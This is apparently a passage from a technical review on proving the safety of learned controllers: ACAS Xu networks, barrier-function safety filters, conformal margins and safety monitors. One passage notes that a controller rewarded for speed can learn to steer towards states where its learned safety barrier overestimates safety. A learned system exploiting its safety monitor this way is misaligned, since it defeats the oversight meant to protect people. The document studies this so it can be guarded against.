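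The remaining two properties failed. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, which the researchers considered acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The other failure was a real discrepancy, in which one network contradicted the table on some inputs. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. A table could be corrected with a local edit, but researchers have to run the proofs again after retraining a network.

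Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". A network could pass all ten and still alternate between advising left and right turns until the aircraft collided. A proof that rules this out has to include the motion of the aircraft, as theirs does. They divide the possible situations into small cells and use a verification tool to find every advisory the network can give in each cell. From these they compute which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and they repeat this until the set of reachable cells stops changing or includes a near-collision. The method assumes that any advisory found in a cell could come from any point in it, so it covers everything the real system can do and some things it can't. A proof of safety therefore applies to the real system, but a near-collision found this way may be one that the real system would never reach.

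This method proved that aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart under a simplified version of ACAS Xu, with fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, exact turns and an intruder that flies straight. Analysing the networks' outputs took 227 processor-hours. The proof was sensitive to its assumptions. In a companion system that gives climb and descend advisories, a pilot delay of three seconds made near-collisions reachable, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the previous instruction. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a hand-written rule against a second reversal. They could not prove that the first system, which advises turns, was safe with position errors of 5%.

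### Working backwards from a near-collision

Other early closed-loop studies of the 45 networks, such as *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021), examined selected scenarios. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) aimed to cover the full operating range, with own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. They favoured the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system would face much harder conditions, and a failure under these assumptions can't be caused by sensor noise or a slow pilot.

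The method starts from the near-collisions. It rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, which divides all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, a program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the rounded situations in that region and keeps those in which the networks give the advisory that leads to the near-collision. The program repeats these steps for each earlier second. If no earlier situations remain, the group is unreachable. If the search reaches a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system acts, it has found a path from a harmless start to a near-collision.

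Because rounding changes the inputs slightly, such a path might not exist in the real system. Bak and Tran therefore replay it with the original networks and exact inputs. They make the grid finer and search again if the aircraft miss each other. They prove that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a near-collision in the original one.

Bak and Tran's search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the system orders a turn at once, but the own aircraft is too slow for the turn to help. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. They were more worried by a second case, in which the intruder approaches from behind while the own aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path. The system orders a turn back into that path, causing a near-collision that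 would not otherwise have happened.

In a third case, the cause may be how the networks receive their inputs. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the own aircraft, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but a network receives them as opposite ends of a scale.

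Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With this restriction and a finer grid, they proved the system safe in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. Those speeds are around the speed of sound, so the result is of little use for most unmanned aircraft. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another near-collision in the original system. The proof also covers only the version with rounded inputs. Bak and Tran suggest that building the rounding step into the aircraft's software, which would make the proof apply, could be a route to certification. The network would then behave like a large lookup table again, with a finite number of cases to check, but would fit in a few megabytes.

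To measure how well random simulation finds such failures, they also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same height, drawing starting positions and speeds evenly from the whole operating range. On average, 17.07 encounters per batch ended in a near-collision, or about one in 88,000. This rate is a poor estimate of the risk in real traffic, where speeds and positions are not spread evenly. The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. In all 150 million runs, no failure had the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

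Encounters that began at different heights gave an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, or seven in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. By the rule of three, a batch with no near-collisions supports a failure rate below one in 500,000, and the rate across all the batches was indeed below that. But it would have been wrong to conclude from such a batch that the networks were safe in every encounter.

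### Was the table any safer?

Bak and Tran's results show that the compressed system is unsafe in some encounters. Their paper's title suggests that compression made it unsafe, but they did not run the same search on the original table, so some of the faults could well predate the networks. The networks' range and five advisories come from the table, so a failure that needs a longer range or a sixth advisory to fix it may affect the table too. The jump in the angle looks more like a fault of the networks, since a table can hold the same scores at both ends of the scale.

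Another table in the same family did have faults of this kind. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined the version for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They derived formulas for "safe regions", the positions and speeds from which following a given advisory can't lead to a near-collision as long as the intruder keeps a constant speed and direction. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, then compared the regions with the table's advisory at each of its 648.6 billion grid points.

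At 97.7% of the points, the table's advisory was safe or no advisory could have helped. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the advisory was not provably safe, although a safe one existed. These figures assume that the pilot reacts after three seconds; with an immediate reaction, the share of these counterexamples was 2.4%. In one of them, the aircraft is climbing and would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude. The table's advisory is "do not climb", the pilot levels off, and a near-collision follows about 20 seconds later. The cause was largely an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers began to correct.

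The 2.3% figure overstates the danger. Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot follows an advisory forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it a second later, and often would. They also left out the corrections that the system applies in flight, for example near the ground. But the check was also incomplete, because it covered only the grid points. Between those points, the system blends the scores of neighbouring entries, so an advisory that is not the best at any corner of a cell can be the best in the middle. Even with a readable table and a check of every entry, they could not establish what the system does in every situation.

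*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* provides the fairest comparison. In 2020, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones, and analysed the table and the networks under identical closed-loop assumptions. The networks took up 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the table, and gave the table's advisory in 94.4% of states. The researchers used the method of cells and reachable sets, with speeds fixed at 186 feet per second for the own aircraft and 142 for the intruder. The results below give the smallest separation, in feet, that they could prove. Anything under 500 means the proof failed.

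| Permitted error in turn rate (degrees per second) | Table, heights may differ | Networks, heights may differ | Table, same height | Networks, same height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.4 | not given | not given | 485 | 922 |

The networks could be proved safe in every condition where the table could, and in some where it could not. Their advisories differed from the table's in more than 5% of states, so good results over time did not require a high agreement rate. Some of the networks' advantage may come from the verification method, which treats a cell more cautiously when several advisories are possible in it. A table whose advisories change often between neighboring states may have more such cells. For both the table and the networks, a failed proof doesn't show that a near-collision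 can happen.

The comparison also leaves out the conditions in which Bak and Tran found most of their failures. Irfan and colleagues tested one pair of speeds, with the own aircraft faster than the intruder. In the encounters that failed in Bak and Tran's same-height simulations, the own aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. Running Bak and Tran's backward search on the original ACAS Xu table would show which faults the table does not share. The search needs only a controller that gives an advisory for each rounded situation, so it should be easier to run on a table than on a network.

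### Proving agreement box by box

Damour and colleagues instead accepted the table as the definition of correct behaviour, since aviation authorities had already recognised it as part of a standard. They then looked for every region where a network might depart from the table, and kept the table for those regions.

One way to check the network against the table is to divide the input space into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid. The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there is one that the table can also give somewhere in that box. A fast tool called DeepPoly may overestimate the range of the network's outputs, so it can confirm that a box passes but can't show that one fails. It took about 15 minutes for each design. Reluplex and a similar tool then checked the undecided boxes, which took between 48 and 63 hours. In flight, a small program checks which box the aircraft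 is in. The system uses the network if it passed in that box, and a stored extract of the table otherwise.

As in the learned Bloom filter, the backup stores only the cases the model gets wrong, and the model trains on everything it has to reproduce. Damour and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting.

The memory needed to store the exceptions depended on the network. For the five of the 45 earlier networks that apply when both aircraft are at the same height, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kB. At 24 bytes for the corners of a box, that is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. For two designs that Damour and colleagues trained, the list took up about 4 kB, or some 170 boxes. One of these designs had the same layer sizes as the earlier networks, so the improvement must have come largely from the training.

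The guarantee is slightly weaker than identical behaviour. In 87% of the boxes the table gives only one advisory, and a network that passes there must give the same one. In the rest, the table switches between advisories somewhere inside the box, and the network may switch at a different point. Over many seconds, these differences could change the course of an encounter. They would do no harm if the table had already been proved safe by the method of cells with the same boxes, because that method allows every advisory the table gives anywhere in a box. The proof would then also cover the hybrid. The hybrid would still have the table's faults, including any like those that Jeannin and colleagues found.

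Unlike a network alone, the hybrid also makes local edits possible again. If engineers find a region where the network behaves badly, they can add that region's boxes to the exceptions and store a better advisory there.

So far the method covers only a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly at the same height and fixed their speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes in the three dimensions of distance, direction and relative heading. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft mostly receive similar advisories. Bak and Tran's results give reason to doubt this, because many of the failures they found involved a slow own aircraft and an intruder more than twice as fast as the one Damour and colleagues assumed.

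Covering all speeds would take 121 times as many boxes, or about 36.8 million. If the same share of them failed, the exceptions would take up roughly 0.8 MB for the researchers' own networks and nearly 200 MB for the earlier ones. The slower checks take 48 hours or more for one pair of speeds, so covering all speeds would take most of a year on the same equipment, although the checks can run in parallel. Including encounters at different heights would increase both the storage and the checking time. The approach therefore seems feasible for a network trained to match the table very closely, but much less attractive for one that matches it only in most places.

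### Rounding errors and unfinished standards

Most of these proofs treat a network as an exact mathematical function, but computers round the result of each operation. Rounding also affects the verification tools. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct. They suggest repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic, or having the tool produce a proof that a separate program can check. Damour and colleagues relied on Reluplex for some of their boxes, so the hybrid's verification has the same limitation.

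Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about their formulas, so their results include the networks' rounding, provided that the flight computer rounds the same way as the test machine. Their program still calculates with regions of positions and speeds, and they mention numerical trouble at the edges of those regions.

Even a flawless proof would not be enough to put a network on an aircraft, because manufacturers must also satisfy regulators that they developed the software according to recognised standards. The existing standards were written for programs in which engineers can trace each requirement to the part that fulfils it, and a trained network has no such parts. In 2019 the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee to write a standard for aviation systems that use machine learning,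 known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE opened a draft to public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a later target of 31 December 2026.

ACAS Xu has served as a test case for this work. Damour and colleagues wrote a structured safety argument for their hybrid. The argument has 120 elements, each a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. They consider the ten properties from Reluplex insufficient for certification because nothing ties them to the official requirements for ACAS Xu. Agreement with the table is tied to those requirements because the table is part of them. They also planned simulations to compare the hybrid with the table, in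 case box-by-box agreement had missed something. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), applies the draft standard to the same system and warns that parts of its argument may have to change once the standard is final.

Most learned components have no table to check them against. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing. They write that existing standards may not be adequate for such systems, and that studying a model in isolation is not enough. Under their safety argument, a product counts as safe if its makers can show that it has the three "Overarching Properties" of intent, correctness and innocuity. The FAA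 and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative route to approval, but the report does not represent FAA policy.

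## Robot safety filters: from derived formulas to learned ones

A safety filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller may be a program, a neural network or a person with a joystick, and it proposes a command many times a second. The filter passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the safe command closest to it. For example, a drone pilot can fly freely across a park, but close to a tree the filter makes the drone slow down or turn even if the pilot pushes the stick forward.

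Proofs about ACAS Xu had to cover whole encounters between two aircraft, because the aircraft can collide even if each advisory is correct on its own. A filter based on a control barrier function needs only one check per step. The check uses a formula whose current value already accounts for what can happen later, so a robot that passes it at every step stays safe indefinitely. Engineers derived the first of these formulas by hand, for adaptive cruise control. Many newer filters replace the formula with a neural network, which requires a new proof that the check is sufficient.

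### One inequality at each step

The robot's state *x* is a list of numbers, such as its position and speed, and *u* is the command. The state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes what happens without any command and *g* describes the command's effect. A barrier function *h* gives every state a number. The states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the safe set, which must not contain any collision. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

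∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α* · *h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the command *u*, and *α* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The inequality lets *h* fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where *h* is large, but not at all at the edge, where *h* is zero. A function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one command the robot can execute satisfies the inequality.

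At each step the filter takes the controller's proposal *u*₀ and solves a small optimisation problem, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives in its standard form:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² over all available commands *u* that satisfy the inequality

If the proposal already satisfies the inequality, the solution is the proposal itself. The inequality is linear in *u*, so a computer can solve the problem fast enough to do so at every step.

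The proof that the robot never leaves the safe set is short. Under the filter, d*h*/d*t* + *αh* is never negative. Multiplied by e^(*αt*), this expression is the rate of change of e^(*αt*)*h*, so e^(*αt*)*h* never falls. Therefore

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) · e^(−*αt*)

and an *h* that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), by Ames and colleagues, proves results of this kind for a wider class of functions. The controller's proposal appears nowhere in the argument, so this worst-case guarantee covers any controller, including a badly trained or malicious one.

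### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is *d* metres from a wall, moves towards it at speed *v* and can brake at up to *a* = 5 m/s². An emergency stop takes *v*²/(2*a*) metres, so a natural barrier function is the distance that would be left over:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop, so *h* is *d* − 10. If *u* is the car's acceleration, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − (*v*/*a*)*u*. Full braking, *u* = −*a*, makes this rate zero. The car therefore has a command that keeps *h* from falling in every state of the safe set, so *h* is a valid barrier function.

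Solving the inequality for *u* gives the filter's rule:

*u* ≤ −*a* · (1 − *αh*/*v*)

With *α* = 1 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s may still accelerate at 5 m/s² when it is 30 m from the wall. At the same speed, it may at most hold its speed at 20 m, must brake at 2.5 m/s² at 15 m, and must brake fully at 10 m.

The simpler formula *h* = *d* would not work. It excludes every state in which the car is inside the wall, but *d* falls at the rate *v* whatever the brakes are doing at that moment. If the car is still moving when *d* reaches zero, no command can stop it instantly.

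### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on a correct model of the robot. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 m/s². If it starts full braking 10 m from the wall, as the formula permits, it hits the wall at √(100 − 2 · 4 · 10), or about 4.5 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still stays within a "relaxation" of the original set. An engineer who knows how large the disturbances can get can add a safety margin to allow for them.

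The motors and brakes also have to be strong enough to meet the safety requirements. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimisation can have no solution when those requirements conflict with the limits of the actuators. A filter might have to brake hard for the wall, for example, while a second rule forbids hard braking because a lorry is close behind. For linear systems with linear safety limits, they derive tests that show in advance where a solution always exists. Outside that region, the filter needs a fallback.

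The proof also treats time as continuous, while a real filter updates its command at intervals and works from imperfect sensors. Even when every assumption holds, the proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies unwanted resting points and endless loops in filtered systems. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar may stop safely in front of it and never reach its goal.

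### Why engineers learn the barrier

The strongest reason to switch to learned filters is that many robots have no hand-derived barrier. School physics is enough to derive one for the car, but *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes finding a barrier function as an ongoing challenge. A common method, sum-of-squares programming, searches among polynomials. It generally requires the robot's physics to be polynomial too, and someone has to choose suitable terms. Even for a standard test problem with two state variables, the kind of barrier that one such method looks for reportedly doesn't exist below degree six.

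Another method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes whether the best possible control could still avoid failure from each state on a grid. This gives the largest possible safe set, up to the accuracy of the grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that an earlier method used a four-dimensional grid and that a full model of a quadrotor drone would need twelve dimensions. With 50 points per dimension, the grid would grow from about 6 million points to about 2 × 10²⁰.

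The alternative to a learned barrier is therefore often no barrier, although engineers have some options in between. One is a backup barrier function, for which they write only an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. Before allowing a command, the filter simulates the manoeuvre from the state the command would lead to and checks that it ends safely. This blocks some commands that would be safe with a better manoeuvre. *Transferable Neural CBFs* uses such simulations to label training data and as a safeguard in operation. Language models may also reduce the number of systems without a formula. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), they write certificates of this general kind, which are then verified by solvers or the proof checker Lean.

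An early learned filter left the safety limits hand-written and learned only how commands affect them. Dalal and colleagues described it in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) as a "safety layer" for a robot that learns by trial and error. Each limit concerns a measurable quantity *c*, such as a temperature or the distance from a boundary, which must stay below a value *C*. A network trained on logged random actions estimates how strongly each part of the command will change *c* by the next step. The layer treats this effect as linear and solves

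minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² over all commands *u* with *c*(*x*) + *w*(*x*) · *u* ≤ *C*

where *w*(*x*) is the network's output. If only one limit matters at a time, the solution is a formula: the layer subtracts just enough of *w*(*x*) from the proposed command to meet the limit. In simulated tasks, Dalal and colleagues report that the layer prevented violations during training, where penalties in the reward did not.

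The method has no proof like the one for barrier functions, because *w* is an estimate and the layer looks only one step ahead. If the limit were on the car's distance from the wall and each step lasted 0.1 seconds, a car moving at 10 m/s would be about 1 m from the wall before the next step looked dangerous, but it needs 10 m to stop. Whoever chooses *c* therefore has to make it account for later steps, as *h* does by including the stopping distance.

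Neural barrier functions replace *h* itself with a network that takes the state and outputs the barrier value. Vertovec and colleagues train theirs on sampled states with three main penalties: for values too low in safe states, values too high in unsafe states, and states where no available command satisfies the inequality. Other researchers have learned barriers from expert demonstrations, as described in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026). In either case, good results on the training states do not prove anything about the states between them.

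### Two conditions to prove again

A learned barrier *ĥ* requires proof of two conditions that the derivation of *h* established for the car. Containment means that every state with *ĥ* ≥ 0 is free of collisions. Invariance means that wherever *ĥ* = 0, some available command can keep *ĥ* from falling.

Suppose a network has learned the car's barrier from braking data, but its output is 3 m too high in every state, so *ĥ* = *h* + 3. A simple filter leaves the car alone until the barrier value falls to 1 m, then brakes fully. With the true *h*, a car at 10 m/s starts braking 11 m from the wall and stops 1 m short of it. With *ĥ*, the filter first intervenes at 8 m, where the true *h* is already −2 m. The speed at the wall follows from

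*v*² = 10² − 2 · 5 · 8 = 20

so the car crashes at about 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. This happens to be the speed of the wet-road crash, which the hand-derived formula allowed. Replacing the simple filter with the full inequality hardly helps. With *α* = 1, a car cruising at 10 m/s would begin to brake gently at 17 m and still reach the wall at about 4.3 m/s.

In both versions *ĥ* never becomes negative, and full braking always keeps it constant. Invariance therefore holds, and both versions would pass a test that checked only the value of *ĥ*. Containment fails, because *ĥ* is 0.5 m for a car that touches the wall at 5 m/s. The formula *h* = *d* satisfies containment but not invariance.

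### How a verifier checks a network

A robot can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge, so an exact verifier can focus on the states where *ĥ* = 0. Most exact verifiers require ReLU networks, the type used for ACAS Xu. A ReLU network is linear across any region where the same units are active (output more than zero), so the edge of the safe set is made up of flat pieces.

In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) first cut the state space into boxes and discard those where *ĥ* cannot be zero. In the remaining boxes, they list every combination of active and inactive units that occurs on the edge, which gives them the flat pieces. For each piece, an optimisation program searches for an unsafe state, which would violate containment, and for a state where every available command lets *ĥ* fall, which would violate invariance.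 If it finds neither on any piece, one more check is still needed.

This last check covers the places where pieces meet, because the slope of *ĥ* changes abruptly there. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two state variables and a diamond-shaped safe set. The command can push the state left or right with unlimited force but has no direct effect on its upward movement. On each of the four sides, a strong enough push keeps the state inside. At the top corner, however, the state drifts up and out of the diamond whatever the command, so a verifier that checked only the sides would wrongly approve the barrier.

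The work grows with the number of pieces, which depends on both the network and the number of state variables. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the same group's next verifier, lists the pieces by moving from each one to its neighbours and tries quick tests before slow ones. It also adds a training penalty that favours an edge with fewer pieces. For one spacecraft problem with six state variables, the strongest penalty cut the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe set.

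The table gives some of the largest networks that exact methods have checked. The studies used different test systems and computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Year | Study | State variables | Hidden layers | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | 2 | two of 512 units | 10 minutes | valid |
| 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | 6 | three of 32 | 3.9 hours | valid |
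| 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | 8 | one of 16 | 35 seconds | valid |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | 6 | four of 8 | 60 seconds | valid |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | 8 | four of 16 | 22 seconds | valid |

The eight-variable problem was quicker than the six-variable one because its edges had fewer pieces. In the 2023 study, the largest network for six variables had 207,405 pieces, and the one for eight variables had 37. General-purpose solvers usually failed to finish within three hours, even with two or three variables. But none of these systems has as many variables as a full quadrotor model, and the 2024 paper still describes higher dimensions as challenging.

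Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, found a weakness in the 2023 verifier. Its verdict is reliable only if the optimisation program finds the true optimum each time. For nonlinear systems, such programs often stop at a worse solution, so the verifier can miss a violation. Ren, Xue and colleagues show that it is enough to check one condition on each piece, without going through every combination of pieces that meet. Their method can also prove a network wrong, whereas a failed test in the older method left the question open. However, they consider systems whose controller is already fixed, which are easier to verify because there is no need to search for a suitable command.

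The tests covered 24 trained networks on systems with two to six state variables. Seventeen were valid and seven were not. The older method confirmed five, all on the two-variable system, and in the other cases gave no answer or ran out of memory. The slowest of the new checks took 8.6 hours, for a six-variable system and a network with just two layers of 12 units. That network was invalid. Seven failures out of 24 are a good reason not to rely on training alone, though the rate would differ for other systems and training methods.

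Vertovec and colleagues speed up the check by calculating upper and lower bounds instead of exact values. Their program divides the state space into small simplices (triangles, or their equivalents in more dimensions) and bounds *ĥ*, its slope and the robot's motion in each. If the bounds prove both conditions, the simplex passes. If they prove a violation, the network fails. Otherwise the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and checks the pieces. The bounds may be loose, but they always contain the true values. The method also works for networks with smooth units.

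On an ordinary graphics card, the program certified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. A general-purpose solver took 635 seconds on a smaller network that the new program certified in 1.7 seconds. The slowest run took 36 minutes and examined 3 million regions, though its network had only two layers of 64 units. One test system was a cart with a pole balanced on it, which has four state variables. Its safe set limits the cart's position but puts no separate limit on the pole.

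As with the ACAS Xu networks, a learned filter needs a new proof after every retraining. If the car gets new brakes, an engineer using the derived formula only has to change *a*.

### Margins that hold most of the time

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can measure its errors on sample states and subtract a margin from its output. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that margin. Suppose they set aside 999 states not used in training. For each, they simulate what happens and record how much *ĥ* overstates the true safety value, or zero if it doesn't. They sort the 999 errors and use the 950th smallest as the margin. If a new state comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order. The probability that this error is no larger than the margin is therefore at least 95%, regardless of how the network works inside.

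*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies this idea to learned barriers. It estimates a margin *δ* such that, among states with a learned value above *δ*, the probability of being unsafe is below a chosen limit. It then subtracts *δ* from the function everywhere, which leaves the slope unchanged. For the car whose barrier is always 3 m too high, the margin would be 3 m, and subtracting it would correct the barrier exactly. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) calculates a similar margin for barriers learned from expert demonstrations. It describes choosing the margin as a balance, because too small a margin permits violations and too large a one makes the robot needlessly cautious.

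This is a statistical guarantee. Suppose *ĥ* were 1 m too high in 98% of states and 3 m too high in the rest. The 95% margin would almost certainly be 1 m. In the remaining 2% of states, a car at 10 m/s with the simple filter would always start braking at 9 m and hit the wall at 3.2 m/s.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tried the approach on a simulated car that must overtake one vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The problem has ten state variables, more than any in the table above. They used reinforcement learning to train five filters, each with two networks. One network estimates how safe a state is, and the other takes over driving when that estimate, minus a conformal margin, falls to zero. They set the margins using 10,000 states, with a target error rate of 6%.

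Without a filter, the car collided or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. Each of the five filters alone cut that rate to between 2% and 22%, and all five combined cut it to 4%. Even the worst filter more than halved the violations, which supports the case for learned filters where no derived one exists. But 50 trials is a small sample, and the difference between 2% and 4% is a single trial.

The filter with the largest margin performed worst. Braking earlier is always safer in the example of the car and the wall, but here a large margin makes the second network take over far from danger, in situations it had seldom been trained on. Tabbara and colleagues think it behaved unpredictably there. The larger margin also undermines the conformal guarantee, which requires new states to come from the same source as the 10,000 collected earlier. They had collected those with a filter that used no margin,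 and adding one changes which states the car reaches.

To remedy this, they test the finished system as a whole by running it *N* times from fresh starting positions and counting the *k* runs that end in a violation. The probability of a safe run then follows a known distribution, Beta(*N* − *k*, *k* + 1). For two violations in 50 runs, this puts the violation rate below about 12% with 95% confidence. For *k* = 0, the calculation reduces to the rule of three. The test gives a valid bound for the complete system, but it doesn't show why the filter works or which starting positions are dangerous.

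### When the controller learns

A developer may measure how often a safety monitor prevents a crash and then go on improving the controller it watches. It is tempting to keep using the old figure and estimate

crashes with the monitor = crashes without it × (1 − catch rate)

where the catch rate is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevents. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether the catch rate stays the same. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulated town and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was hand-written and never changed. It used laser measurements to track objects ahead and braked according to a stopping-distance rule, much like the one for the car and the wall.

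Each version of the controller drove in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each crash with the monitor on for the last two seconds, to see whether the monitor would have braked in time. The table compares the second and fifth versions in normal traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km, no monitor | Catch rate | Crashes per km, with monitor |
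|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version alone crashed 26% less often than the second alone, but when both had the monitor, the fifth crashed 18% more often. Further training mostly taught the controller to avoid crashes that the monitor would have caught anyway, and the crashes that remained were harder to prevent. Averaged over four traffic conditions, the fifth version with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. An estimate based on the second version's catch rate would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

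The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and all five versions came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their set-up also could not produce crashes caused by the monitor itself, such as rear-end collisions after sudden braking. Still, the monitor prevented more than half of the crashes in every condition, so removing it would have made every version more dangerous.

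The weak point was relying on a catch rate, which depends on both the monitor and the controller. Replacing the monitor with a readable rule would not have fixed this, since the monitor was already hand-written. A verified barrier filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the controller, because its proof covers every command the controller could propose. In the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, a general-purpose solver rejected one neural barrier because a particular drone controller would have violated the inequality. The barrier was still valid, since a filter would have replaced the controller's command with a permitted one.

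A filter with a conformal margin lacks this independence. A retrained controller takes the robot into different states, where the measured errors may no longer be typical. If the controller trains with the filter running and is rewarded for speed, training can also push it towards states where *ĥ* is too high, because it can earn more reward there. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part. Any count of trips without a violation therefore restarts from zero each time they retrain the controller.

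## Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Engineers usually build a barrier function from a failure they can define, such as hitting a wall. Other failures are harder to define. Most drivers recognise tailgating, but a safe distance depends on speed, weather and what the car in front might do. In inverse constraint learning, engineers collect demonstrations from people or programs that behave safely, and an algorithm infers the forbidden region from what the demonstrators avoid. The inferred region replaces a written rule of the form "never enter this region". It can cover dangers nobody has managed to write down, but it misses those the demonstrators had no reason to approach. It can also fail on a machine that brakes or turns less well than theirs.

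### Inferring a forbidden square

If a safe demonstrator passes up a better route, something probably ruled that route out. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate routes that cost less than the demonstrated ones and treat them as unsafe. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible constraints by how well they explain the demonstrations. Their method needs a model of the environment and a known reward. It assumes that a demonstrator picks the route *ξ* with probability

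*P*(*ξ*) = e^(*R*(*ξ*)) / *Z*

where *R*(*ξ*) is the route's total reward and *Z* is the sum of e^(*R*) over all permitted routes. Better routes are more likely, but people sometimes take worse ones.

For example, suppose a walker on a three-by-three grid starts in the bottom-left square and has to reach the bottom-right one. The walker can move up, down, left or right, and each step lowers the reward by 2.3 (ln 10), so every extra step makes a route ten times less likely. Eleven routes reach the goal without visiting a square twice. The direct route takes two steps, through the bottom-middle square, and has a probability of 97%. But all ten demonstrators take a four-step route that goes up, along the middle row and down again, which has a probability of just under 1%.

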